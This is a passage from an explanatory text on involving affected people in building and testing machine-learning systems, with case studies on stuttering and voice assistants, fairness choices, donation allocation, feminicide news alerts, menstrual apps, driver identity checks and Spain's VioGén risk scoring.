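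The researchers also collected recordings from 91 people, 53 of whom had answered the survey. Each person recorded 121 commands in their own words, and most also dictated ten messages. They used the recordings of the first 50 people to adjust Apple's speech recogniser and tested it on those of the other 41, who all had a moderate or severe stutter.

The endpointer is the part of the recogniser that decides when to stop listening. It repeatedly estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, and stops once the estimate passes a threshold. Stopping too soon, a false positive, is worse than waiting needlessly. If it were nine times as bad, the formula would give a threshold of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. This is approximate, because the endpointer decides again every moment and the harm from waiting builds up.

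Apple's standard threshold cut off about 3% of requests from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of requests from the 41 people in the test group, and more than half for seven of them. The researchers calculated three higher thresholds, one each for mild, moderate and severe stutters, that would have cut off 3% of requests from people in the first group with that severity.

| Endpointer setting | Requests cut off | Median delay after speech | Delay exceeded in 5% of requests |
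|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

Lea and colleagues highlight the mild setting, which reduced cut-offs by 79.1% and added 1.2 seconds to the median delay. They aimed for a cut-off rate of 3% because that was the rate for everyone else. The survey had established that people disliked cut-offs, but respondents had not been asked how long they would wait to avoid one.

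The table gives an idea of how that answer would affect the choice of setting. If we treat the median delay as an average, the mild setting prevents about 19 cut-offs per 100 requests and adds 122 seconds of waiting, or 6.5 seconds for each cut-off prevented. Moving from mild to moderate adds about 22 seconds for each further cut-off prevented, and moving from moderate to severe adds about 54. Someone who would wait up to ten seconds to avoid a cut-off should choose the mild setting, while someone who would wait up to 30 should choose the moderate one. For a person who does not stutter, the mild setting could prevent at most three cut-offs per 100 requests, so if it delayed their replies by as much, they would wait at least 41 seconds for each cut-off prevented. Lea and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a few settings.

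Their other two changes dealt with misheard words. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the speaker intended. In the test group it was 25.4%, and 81% of the errors were extra words, often because the recogniser turned a repeated syllable into a separate word. The researchers made the recogniser favour likely word sequences more strongly and penalised extra words more heavily, which reduced the error rate to about 12.4%. They then removed fillers and unlikely repetitions from the transcript, which reduced it to 9.9%. The share of requests that the assistant would have misunderstood fell from 10.4% to 5.4%.

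As in the StammerTalk tests, these rates depend on what counts as a correct transcript. Here it contained only the words the speaker intended. Annotators had to guess which words those were, and the clean-up could remove a deliberate repetition, such as the second "so" in "I am so so happy".

Changing the threshold could not help with some of the complaints. Of the 59 people who had used voice assistants, 22 did not want others to hear them talking to one, and 13 found that speaking took too much physical effort. For these people, letting them type requests is the better change. Some phones also let users hold down a button while speaking, so the endpointer isn't needed. All 27 survey respondents whose device offered this found it useful.

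The researchers tested the changes to the recogniser on recordings that people had made alone in quiet rooms. Nobody in the study used the adjusted version, and the researchers named a trial with people who stutter as the next step.

General improvements to Apple's recogniser had also helped. Its error rate on the recordings of all 91 people fell from 29.5% with the 2017 version to 19.9% with the 2022 version. Li and Wu's 2024 tests of Whisper suggest that a gap in accuracy between mild and severe stuttering remained.

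### Twenty-six people choose fairness rules

An objective can also include a fairness requirement. The developer can add a penalty, so that training minimises the average loss plus λ times the gap between two groups, where λ is a chosen weight. Alternatively, the developer can set a constraint that rules out every model with a gap above some limit. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.160 and a gap of 12 percentage points, while model B has a loss of 0.165 and a gap of 4 points. A limit of 5 points rules out A, whereas a penalty favours B only if λ is above 0.005 / 0.08 ≈ 0.06. Unlike a constraint, a penalty therefore allows a large enough reduction in loss to outweigh any gap.

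Before using either, someone has to decide which groups to compare, what to measure and how large a gap to allow. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) gave these decisions to people without AI expertise. Each person spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that explained a credit-rating model, its 20 input variables and eight fairness measures. The study analyses the choices of 26 people.

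On average, participants wanted to check six variables for unfairness. Most chose gender, age and foreign-worker status, as experts usually do, but 15 also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, and one called judging people by this "nonsense".

None of the 26 participants chose statistical parity (here, equal rates of good ratings), one of the measures experts use most. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's rating stay the same if only one fact, such as age, were different. Many also chose equal opportunity, which requires that applicants who deserve a good rating be equally likely to get one, whatever their group. Twenty participants used different measures for different variables. Some combined two measures, for example by requiring both counterfactual fairness and equal opportunity for gender.

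They also set strict limits. For the most popular combinations, the average gap they would accept was between 3% and 6%, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. But the program did not show participants how many more wrong ratings a stricter limit might cause, and some might have relaxed their limits if it had.

Enforcing a strict limit also takes a lot of data. The program used 200 test applicants. Suppose 60 of them are women, and the model gives good ratings to 70% of both women and men in the long run. A test of this size would still show a gap of more than five points about half the time, by chance. A team that adopts a five-point limit would need several thousand test cases to enforce it reliably.

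The researchers recruited 30 people but excluded four from the analysis because they thought about fairness differently. These four cared about which facts the model used to judge whether someone could afford a loan, and did not want to compare its results across groups. Excluding them made the analysis more coherent, but a developer should also take their view into account, which in this case would mean changing the input variables.

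### Letting the public rule options out

Fairness measures are only a few of the choices that shape a model. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about eight choices in building and testing a model. Their hypothetical model predicted whether low-income Americans had public health coverage, so that an agency could direct information campaigns at people without it. Four choices concerned the model, such as whether to use race as an input, and four concerned how to test it. Together they allowed 16,352 different models and 48 ways to test each one.

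The researchers recruited 517 people, mostly through a music website that paired the questions with a game about recognising AI-generated songs. About half of the participants wanted to train the model on data from every racial group. They did better in this respect than many researchers, as 38 of 59 studies using a well-known dataset on reoffending had left some groups out. The participants' most popular model was also close to the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness.

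But the second most popular choice was to train only on data from white people. Simson and colleagues think the wording of the introduction may have influenced this choice, and warn against simply following the majority. Participants also split almost evenly over whether a fair model should find covered people equally often in every group, or be right equally often in every group when it predicts that someone is covered.

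Simson and colleagues suggest giving the public a veto instead, so that developers choose freely among the options people find acceptable. The 16,352 possible models covered 511 combinations of racial groups, so a veto on leaving any group out would reduce them to 32. The developers could then train all 32 and compare them. This seems a better use of public input than asking people to pick a model, because people can recognise an unacceptable practice without understanding all the technical details. Who has the veto still matters. Anyone who found the website could take part in this study, and many participants lived outside the United States and would never be subject to such a model.

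### Letting a model vote for each person

People cannot vote on every decision a system makes, but a model of each person's preferences could be used to vote on their behalf. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built such a system with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had often chosen recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

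The researchers took the relevant factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. Twenty-three participants, drawn from staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the food. For each person, training looked for weights that would reproduce these choices in a simple sum:

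score of a recipient = w₁ × travel time + w₂ × poverty rate + w₃ × weeks since last donation + …

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Writing them helped one volunteer notice that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and she decided that size should not matter. Of the 15 people who completed the study, ten preferred the model trained on their choices and five preferred their own rules. One man chose his own rules because he trusted what he had thought through, even though they matched only 76% of his later choices, compared with 90% for the trained model.

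For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants also discussed how many votes each group should have and, on average, gave 46% to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the total vote.

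An invented donation shows how much these shares can matter. Suppose everyone within a group agrees on the ranking.

| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Poorest area | Nearest | Largest |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Poorest area | Nearest | Largest |
| Volunteers | 19 | Nearest | Largest | Poorest area |
| Donors | 11 | Nearest | Poorest area | Largest |

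The pantry in the poorest area gets 2 × 46 + 2 × 24 + 11 = 151 points and the nearest one gets 130, so the food goes to the poorest area. If each group had 25 votes, the nearest pantry would win by 150 points to 125.

In tests on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the charity's staff had, without being less efficient. The people who ate the food had no vote, because the charity did not have their contact details and the researchers expected them to know too little about the charity's operations to weigh the effects on everyone involved. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

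### Do the weights match the reasoning?

The models in WeBuildAI, like many such models, assume that each factor has a fixed weight. Keswani and colleagues questioned this assumption. Their 20 participants discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their reasons. Half of the participants used cut-offs or otherwise did not weigh a fact in proportion to its value. For example, one woman thought it mattered whether a patient had dependents, but not how many. A weighted sum would count a second dependent as much as the first.

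The importance of one fact could also depend on another. Two participants thought a patient's children should count only if they were young. Others ignored small differences between patients, or considered a second fact only when patients were nearly equal on the first. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said that the number of hours a patient could work should not matter, then used it as a sign of quality of life.

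A developer can correct some of these faults. If people care only whether a patient has dependents, the model can use a yes-or-no variable, and an extra variable can represent young children. Interviews reveal which variables to add. Changes of mind are harder to correct for, since a model trained on someone's first answers may represent an opinion she no longer holds. She could answer again after a discussion, as 13 of the WeBuildAI participants did when they retrained their models.

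Simple sums can still predict choices fairly well. For eight people who left the WeBuildAI study early, the trained models were correct about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy may be good enough for suggesting where to send a carload of bread when a staff member makes the final decision. In kidney allocation, a wrong prediction could lead to someone's death, and a patient who is refused a kidney will want to know why. One participant in the kidney study worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process", and 17 of the 20 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight.

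### Training on questionnaire answers

A developer can also ask people how satisfied they are and train the model on their answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. Kuaishou's recommender had learned mainly from behaviour such as watching and liking, which is only a proxy for satisfaction. The company now asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and they can answer that they are satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain.

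Answers are scarce. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond, which gives at most 100 answers per million views. In ordinary training, the data on behaviour would swamp them. The researchers therefore gave the answers their own part of the model and their own terms in the objective:

total loss = behaviour loss + λ₁ × questionnaire loss + λ₂ × alignment loss

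The behaviour loss is high when the model ranks a video that a user ignored above one the user engaged with. The questionnaire loss trains the separate part to rank satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones, and the alignment loss pulls the main ranking towards that part's ranking. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the questionnaire answers count compared with behaviour.

In a seven-day experiment in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent. These gains are small but could add up on a large platform.

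The experiment measured satisfaction by asking the same question that the model was trained on, so it cannot show whether people were more satisfied in any broader sense. A model can get better answers to that question without making people more satisfied. The question can appear after only seven seconds, and nobody asks people the next day whether they regret the time they spent watching, so training may favour videos with a pleasing start over those that people are glad to have watched.

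The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 people see the question after a video, and 400 of them are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied viewers and 1% of the others answer, the company receives 12 satisfied answers and 6 dissatisfied ones. It would conclude that 67% of viewers were satisfied, when only 40% were.

To check the answers, Li and colleagues compared them with behaviour and found that people engaged more with videos they called satisfying. This is reassuring, but the answers are most useful when they differ from behaviour, as when someone watches a video to the end and then says she is dissatisfied. An interviewer could ask such viewers what went wrong. The company could also ask a random sample of users a different question a week later and never train on the answers, which would give it a measure of satisfaction that the model has not been trained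 to improve.

### When people want different things

Averaging people's answers is the easiest way to settle a disagreement, but the result depends on what the developer averages. Suppose five people say they would let the filter hide 1, 2, 4, 10 and 50 harmless messages to catch one more threat. The average ratio is 13.4, which gives a threshold of 0.07. If the developer converts each answer to a threshold before averaging, the result is 0.23. The median answer, 4, gives 0.2 either way and would not change if the last person said 500. But that person may be the one who gets death threats, and the median doesn't reflect how much worse a missed threat is for her.

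An average also depends on whom the team interviewed. If 12 participants receive abuse and three have had harmless posts hidden, the average will mostly reflect what the 12 want. The team should calculate a separate average for each group and then decide openly how much weight to give each.

A constraint can protect a minority when the threshold with the lowest average cost would harm them. For example, the team could consider only thresholds that hide no more than 5% of any group's harmless posts, then choose the one with the lowest total cost. But if another group insists that the filter catch 90% of threats, there may be no threshold that meets both demands. The team then needs a better model, or one of the groups has to accept less than it asked for.

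Separate models or settings avoid the conflict if each person's choice affects only that person. A voice assistant can be set to wait longer for someone who stutters to finish speaking, without delaying anyone else's replies. The Uli participants could accept a filter that hid too much because it changed only what they saw. Separate settings work less well if people don't know about them, so the default still matters. They also don't help when people compete for the same thing, such as a kidney or a food donation.

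Some disagreements will remain. In one of the kidney comparisons, 12 participants chose one patient and eight chose the other. A formula can turn that split into a decision, but whoever chooses the formula is choosing between the two sides. An accountable institution should make this choice publicly and give its reasons. It should publish the cost ratio or voting weights, say who will bear more of the mistakes, and set a date to reconsider the decision. If 412 Food Rescue published the voting shares, the people who eat the food could at least object that they have no share of the vote.

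## Interviewing after deployment and testing the changes

Activists in many countries keep their own records of feminicide, the gender-related killing of women and girls, because official figures are often incomplete. The Data Against Feminicide project has interviewed 31 organisations that do this since 2020, mostly in the Americas. Most of them looked for cases in the news, but their searches returned many irrelevant articles, so activists spent hours reading about other violent crimes to find the killings they wanted to record, which was distressing. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) describes how the project built a system to reduce this reading, found that it failed some of the groups, and rebuilt it for them.

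### A pilot with seven groups

Each group using the system chooses its own search terms and news sources. Media Cloud, an open platform that collects online news, supplies the matching articles, and a model estimates the probability that each one is relevant. The group gets a daily email with the articles that score above 0.75, and activists still decide which cases to record.

The team labelled 399 English articles with Women Count USA and 424 Spanish ones with Feminicidio Uruguay. For each language, it trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the text and turns the total into a probability. On articles held back from training, the English model classified 84.8% correctly and the Spanish model 81.6%.

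In spring 2021, seven groups tried the alerts for two months. The four in the United States had very different experiences. Women Count USA, which records all feminicides in the country, found the results very relevant. Black Femicide US, which records killings of Black women, found about four in ten articles relevant and kept using the system. The other two groups received almost nothing they could use. They were the Sovereign Bodies Institute, which tracks missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people (a term some Indigenous people use for gender identities outside male and female), and the African American Policy Forum, which monitors police violence against Black women. An activist at the Sovereign Bodies Institute wrote that she was "actually spending more time than usual trawling through potential additions".

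The 84.8% figure could not have revealed this, because the English test articles came from the same collection as the training articles and reflected the needs of a group that records every feminicide. Changing the search terms did not help the two groups either.

### Why the alerts failed two groups

The model had learned to separate feminicides from other crimes, but these groups needed it to pick out a small subset of feminicides. The news also covers their cases differently. Reports often leave out that a victim was Indigenous, and reports of police killings often blame the victim. Many Indigenous news outlets in the United States publish PDFs, which Media Cloud could not easily collect, so some relevant articles never reached the model.

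The team asked both groups for articles from their own databases to use as positive examples, but still took the negative examples from the original dataset. The new models found articles on roughly the right subject but not the right cases. The Policy Forum received many reports of police killing Black men, or of police investigating crimes committed by other people. The Sovereign Bodies Institute received news about task forces on missing Indigenous women. The training data included no articles like these labelled as irrelevant.

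The team then collected negative examples that closely resembled the positive ones, including the models' false alarms and articles from existing datasets on police killings. It also replaced the single label "relevant" with two labels, which for the Policy Forum recorded whether an article described police violence and whether the victim was a woman or girl.

| | Woman or girl killed | Not |
|---|---|---|
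| Police violence | 249 | 168 |
| No police violence | 189 | 136 |

With a single label, the 249 articles in the first cell would be positive and the other 493 equally negative. With two labels, a model can learn each condition from every article that meets it. The most successful version used one classifier for police violence and another for the victim, and multiplied their results:

P(both) = P(police violence) × P(woman or girl killed, given police violence)

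The team trained the second classifier only on articles about police violence. This might matter if, for example, police shot a man and an article quoted his mother and sister at length. The first classifier might give a 90% probability of police violence. A second classifier trained on all the articles might also give a 90% probability that a woman died, because the article mentions women so often. The product, 0.81, would put the article in the email. A second classifier trained only on articles about police violence would have learned from many reports in which female relatives speak about a dead man, so it might give 30%. The product would then be 0.27, which would keep the article out.

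### From 99 in 100 to 12 in 37

The team planned to evaluate the models in three stages so that activists would not spend time on obviously poor ones. The first stage used the labelled articles. In the table, the area under the precision–recall curve measures how well a model ranks relevant articles above irrelevant ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Policy Forum: area | Correct in top 100 | Sovereign Bodies: area | Correct in top 100 |
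|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, one label | 0.881 | 97 | 0.894 | 96 |
| Two classifiers, both trained on all articles | 0.902 | 96 | 0.913 | 95 |
| Two classifiers, the second trained in context | 0.921 | 99 | 0.920 | 97 |

Suresh takes this as support for building context into the model. The areas do improve in the same order for both groups, but in the top 100 the best model beats the simplest by only one or two articles, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

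For the second stage, the researchers ran the best models on live news in December 2021 and judged the results themselves. In two and a half weeks, the Policy Forum's model returned 37 articles, of which 12 described Black women killed by police. The Sovereign Bodies model returned 20 articles in about two weeks, of which ten described specific cases and seven more concerned the wider issue. These results were far better than in the pilot, when both groups received almost nothing relevant. But with so few articles, the Policy Forum model's long-run share of relevant articles could plausibly be from 20% to 49%.

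As with the abuse detectors tested on datasets with little abuse, most of the fall from 99% to 32% is what one would expect when relevant articles are rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of relevant articles and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If a third of the articles are relevant, as in the Policy Forum's dataset, 95% of those it flags will be correct. If only one in 100 is relevant, the same model will be correct for 29% of those it flags.

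Many of the false alarms were understandable. Several were articles about Kim Potter, a female police officer on trial for killing a Black man, Daunte Wright. The team added 30 false alarms to the Policy Forum's dataset and retrained the models. The best model's area under the curve fell by 6%, but the model produced fewer new false alarms on live news. The two areas weren't comparable because the dataset now contained harder articles. A developer who looked only at the area under the curve might have gone back to the worse model.

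In the third stage, activists were to use the new models in their normal work for two months, with weekly discussions and a short survey. This stage was still under way when Suresh finished the thesis, so there were no final results on whether the new alerts reduced the hours of distressing reading. The second stage also counted only the articles that the models returned, so a model that sent ten good articles and missed fifty would have looked as successful as one that sent the same ten and missed none.

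Other problems remained. The Policy Forum's articles had no label for race, because many don't state it and using software to guess race from names or photographs raises ethical problems. So the team could not train the model to find articles about Black women in particular, or measure how well it found them. Most of the Sovereign Bodies examples mentioned missing and murdered Indigenous women explicitly, so the model may miss articles that don't give the victim's identity. Reports also often misgender trans victims, and activists learn of many of those cases through friends and community networks, so a better news classifier might not help much in finding them.

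### Workshops on how the news describes killings

Several members of the project later wanted a dataset that would mark harmful language in the articles, such as blaming the victim, and good language, such as describing a killing as part of a wider pattern. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe the workshops and labelling they organised with 79 people from 35 countries between December 2024 and October 2025.

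The researchers drafted a list of labels from published guidelines and invited activists, journalists and other researchers to criticise it. The first workshop brought together 50 people working in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Translation immediately caused a problem because "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language in the English list, became "crimen pasional" in Spanish, a phrase that people have long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact place of a killing.

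The team therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America and could agree on a working list even when national norms differed. In one discussion, they explained that in Caribbean reporting "machete blows" can mark the people involved as poor, and the group revised the label for presenting people as outsiders. The English speakers came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree despite sharing a language. Sharing an English-language model had likewise not been enough for the four American groups in the pilot.

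Participants also got the team to label photographs as well as text, and added a label for the passive voice when it hides who did the killing. Some noticed problems that the organisers had missed in their own worked examples, including six in one article.

After the workshops, 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, with group chats and weekly calls for support. The first workshop was unpaid. Later ones paid $60, or $100 to people who led discussions, and labelling paid at least $40. Feedback was mostly positive, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have withheld criticism. People who dropped out may also have had different opinions from those who stayed.

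The researchers had hoped to explore tools for journalists but left open whether AI should have any role. Some participants worried that AI would make stories more alike, and one hoped that discussing the coverage would make a tool unnecessary. The workshops improved the labels, but nobody has yet used a model to show whether the new list leads to better reporting.

### Predictions that change what people record

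The activists could check an alert by reading the article, but a menstrual-cycle app's prediction may affect what it predicts. These apps estimate when a period will start, and many also predict moods and symptoms. For *It became a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Zhou, Karaturhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women in northern and central Europe about such apps. The four researchers also used the apps for eight weeks and kept diaries.

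One interviewee said that the prediction "becomes like a horoscope, a bit of a self-fulfilling prophecy". When she saw that she had ovulated, she expected to feel worse for two weeks, which could make her anxious. Another changed the dates of past periods until the app's predictions matched her mood. When a prediction did not fit how they felt, most interviewees questioned themselves, and only two doubted the app.

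The researchers had similar experiences, although they knew what they were looking for. One felt anxious but recorded "obsessive thoughts", which the app had suggested, because it seemed more neutral. Three of the four sometimes felt a symptom or mood after the app had predicted it. One got cramps about an hour after the app predicted them, and thought the prediction might have made her notice a sensation she would otherwise have ignored. None of them could tell whether the predictions were accurate or had affected how they felt. One interviewee had noticed the same effect when she tracked her cycle on paper, so it doesn't require software.

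This matters for training because the records become the labels. Suppose a user normally records a headache on 20% of days, but on 40% of days when the app has predicted one. An app that predicted headaches at random would then appear to pick out days with twice the usual risk. A developer who trained the next version on these records would be training it to predict the app's own effect on what the user records.

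With users' consent, the company could hide some predictions to measure how seeing a prediction affects what people record. If people record headaches on 40% of the days when they see the prediction and on 25% of the days when the app makes the same prediction but hides it, seeing it accounts for the difference of 15 percentage points. The experiment would not show whether people had more headaches or only noticed more of them. As a simpler precaution, Zhou and colleagues suggest encouraging people to record how they feel before they see any prediction.

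The apps worked poorly for people without regular cycles. One researcher has polycystic ovary syndrome, which can make periods irregular, and her apps kept labelling her period "late", even in a mode for irregular cycles. Another was in perimenopause, the years before periods stop, and her app kept predicting a period that never came.

### Drivers who fail a selfie check

In their 2021 proposal, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mentioned ride-hailing drivers who stopped in dangerous places to photograph themselves for an identity check. According to Princeton CITP, co-author Elizabeth Anne Watkins uses interviews, surveys and analysis of online communities to study how people interpret the algorithmic tools they use at work.

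Uber told Privacy International that it does not request a photograph when a driver's speed suggests the car is moving. This is sensible, but it may not cover the situations drivers described. A car waiting at a traffic light has a speed of zero, and a driver may pull over somewhere unsafe because she expects a request or has postponed one.

Accuracy per check also understates how likely a driver is to be wrongly rejected at some point. Suppose an identity check accepts the right driver 99% of the time, and a driver takes one check a day for 250 days. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. At 99.9% accuracy, it is still about 22%. In practice, some drivers probably experience most of the failures. Indian drivers interviewed for a Pulitzer Center report often blamed low light, which would affect people who work at night far more than others.

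The harm from a failure depends on what happens next. Uber says that specialist staff make the final decisions about drivers' accounts. But Computer Weekly's *Unionised drivers call on Microsoft to suspend Uber's Face API licences* reports that a British union had identified seven drivers who lost their jobs and then their licences after failed checks. A union looking for such cases will find the worst ones, so these seven can't be used to estimate how often this happens. They do show that a developer should measure how long a wrongly rejected driver is out of work, as well as how often the software is wrong.

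### Women assessed by VioGén

VioGén helps Spanish police decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks each of 35 indicators, such as threats or jealousy, as present or absent. The program adds up the weights of those present and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". Officers can raise the level but not lower it, and according to a 2014 study they left it unchanged in 95% of cases.

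Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, offered in 2018 to examine VioGén confidentially and free of charge, but the Interior Ministry never accepted. Eticas therefore audited the system from outside, working with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. For *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), Eticas interviewed survivors, lawyers and support organisations, and examined public court records on 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners.

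The audit's summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, reports that over 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire and only 35% knew their risk score. Many had been in shock when they reported the violence and found it hard to understand the questions or answer clearly. These women do not represent everyone VioGén has assessed, but they identified a problem with the questionnaire that changing the model's weights would not fix.

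A single misunderstanding can change a woman's risk level. In one version of VioGén, a score above 21.9 meant medium risk and a score between 9.4 and 21.9 meant low risk. If a woman should score 24 but the officer wrongly marks an indicator worth three points as absent, she scores 21 and is rated low risk. At the time of the audit, police reassessed medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk cases every 60. A clinic or a police force could test for such errors by repeating the questions a few days later and counting how many answers change.

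The court records supplied information that survivors could not. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the audit found 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had earlier reported abuse, and that those with a VioGén score had been rated at "negligible" or "medium" risk. These deaths are a strong reason to investigate, but calculating an error rate would also require the scores of women who were not killed. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

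The audit also raises a problem with VioGén's data. Police learn about new violence only if somebody reports it. If a woman gets a low score, receives little protection and decides that reporting is pointless, the records will show no further assaults and her low score will look correct.

VioGén had 106,992 active cases in November 2026 (Elia, 2026, *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*), about 54% more than in January 2022. In October, the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the system because police rated only 1% of active cases as high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share has hardly changed since 2021, when it was 0.85%. It may be small because extreme violence is rare. But VioGén's designers set the thresholds partly according to the resources available for protection, so a "low" rating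 may also reflect a shortage of police.

In December 2026, the acting interior minister announced a new police assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control, RTVE reports in *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad* (2026). Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the ministry developed new risk factors after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, and that the next government will have to introduce them. The new indicators may well identify dangers that the old ones missed, but they will not help a woman who is too shaken to understand the questions. If they lengthen the interview, they could make it harder for her. The ministry could check for this by asking women about the new questionnaire before police use it everywhere.

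### Testing whether a change helped

When a team changes a system because of interviews, it is tempting to ask the same people whether they like the new version. Many will say yes out of politeness or because somebody finally listened. A better test begins before the change, with a written prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For the news alerts, it might be:

> Over eight weeks, the new model will find at least twice as many relevant cases for the group that tracks Indigenous women, without sending more articles. No other group will lose more than one relevant case in ten.

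The team should then run the old and new models on the same news. If it compared December's results with October's, a widely reported trial in one of those months could make either model look worse. Activists should judge the articles in one mixed list, without knowing which model chose each. Suppose these are the results.

| | Indigenous women: old | New | All feminicides: old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
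| Articles sent | 60 | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Relevant cases | 3 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Share relevant | 5% | 45% | 63% | 67% |

The change worked for the group that tracks Indigenous women. For the group that records all feminicides, the share of relevant articles rose slightly, but the new model lost 30 of the 50 cases. A team that had promised only to raise that share would have counted this as a success. The solution here is easy because each group can have its own model, but separate models would not help patients who compete for the same appointments.

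The table doesn't show the cases that both models missed. The team can estimate how many there are by using cases that the group found another way, such as from families. If the group learned of 20 killings from families and the new model found ten of them, it probably catches about half. The true figure may be lower, since killings that a family publicises may also get more news coverage.

When a change affects what people do, a team can't test the old and new versions on the same person at the same time. A clinic that adds a second phone line can instead compare itself with a similar clinic that didn't. If the no-show rate falls from 25% to 21% at the first clinic and from 25% to 23% at the other over the same months, the second line probably accounts for about two of the four points. Assigning people at random is better where possible, because two clinics are never exactly alike.

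The team should then interview people again, including some who had no part in the first interviews. Even if measurements show that the alerts contain more relevant cases, activists may still be reading everything twice because they don't trust the new model. The interviewer, who should not be the developer, can again ask about one recent occasion: "Tell me about the last alert you opened. What did you do with it?" The interviews should include people whose results got worse. The answers may suggest the next change or a reason to reverse this one.

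### People who gave up on the system

A team that interviews only current users will mostly hear from people for whom the system works well enough and miss those who stopped using it, an error called survivor bias. In the menstrual-app study, 13 of the 14 interviewees still used an app. One of the researchers had stopped using such apps in perimenopause because the predictions were wrong and made her anxious, and she started again only for the study. Much of the evidence about why someone might leave came from her diary.

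Suppose 200 people start using an app, 120 with regular cycles and 80 with irregular ones. After a year, 108 of those with regular cycles and 24 of those with irregular cycles still use it, so the share of users with irregular cycles has fallen from 40% to 18%. If 112 of the 132 remaining users are satisfied, a survey of them would show 85% satisfaction. If everyone who left was dissatisfied, the figure for all 200 would be 56%.

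The same bias can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose an app has 200 users and 120 of them, or 60%, are satisfied. If a new version annoys 50 of the dissatisfied users so much that they leave, 120 of the remaining 150 are satisfied, and the satisfaction rate rises to 80% without anyone becoming happier. The team should therefore accompany every satisfaction score with the number of users who left.

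To include people who have left, the team can draw interviewees from a list of everyone who started in a certain month. When people close an account, the team could ask them one optional question about why, and whether it may contact them. Online forums can help the team reach drivers who have been locked out of an app. People who left have little reason to help the company, so the team may need to pay them more than current users.

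The alerts project was lucky that the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum kept working with the researchers after two months of almost useless emails. If both had stopped replying, the only American groups left in the pilot would have been the two that found the system useful.

Eticas could interview women who had survived violence, but it had to rely on court records for those who had been killed. Relatives and friends may know what the woman who was killed told the police, what she left out and whether she believed anyone would protect her. Investigators of a risk score should interview them too, taking great care over when and how they ask.

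## Why interview findings often fail to change the system

A team can interview the right people, understand them well and still build almost exactly the system it had planned. The interviewer rarely controls the budget, the data or the model's purpose, and the people who do may never read a transcript.

### A car-loan project changes its target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one American company chose what to predict. One of the researchers worked with the company's data science team for six months, observed its projects and conducted more than 50 interviews with staff.

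A subsidiary given the pseudonym CarCorp collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor credit or little credit history, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. It wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. The team's idea of what to predict changed several times.

| What the team wanted to predict | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Whether a lead is good | Staff disagreed about what "good" meant |
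| Whether a particular dealer would finance this person | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| The range that contains the person's credit score | Different suppliers used ranges that overlapped |
| Whether the score is above 500 | The models could barely separate scores close to 500 |

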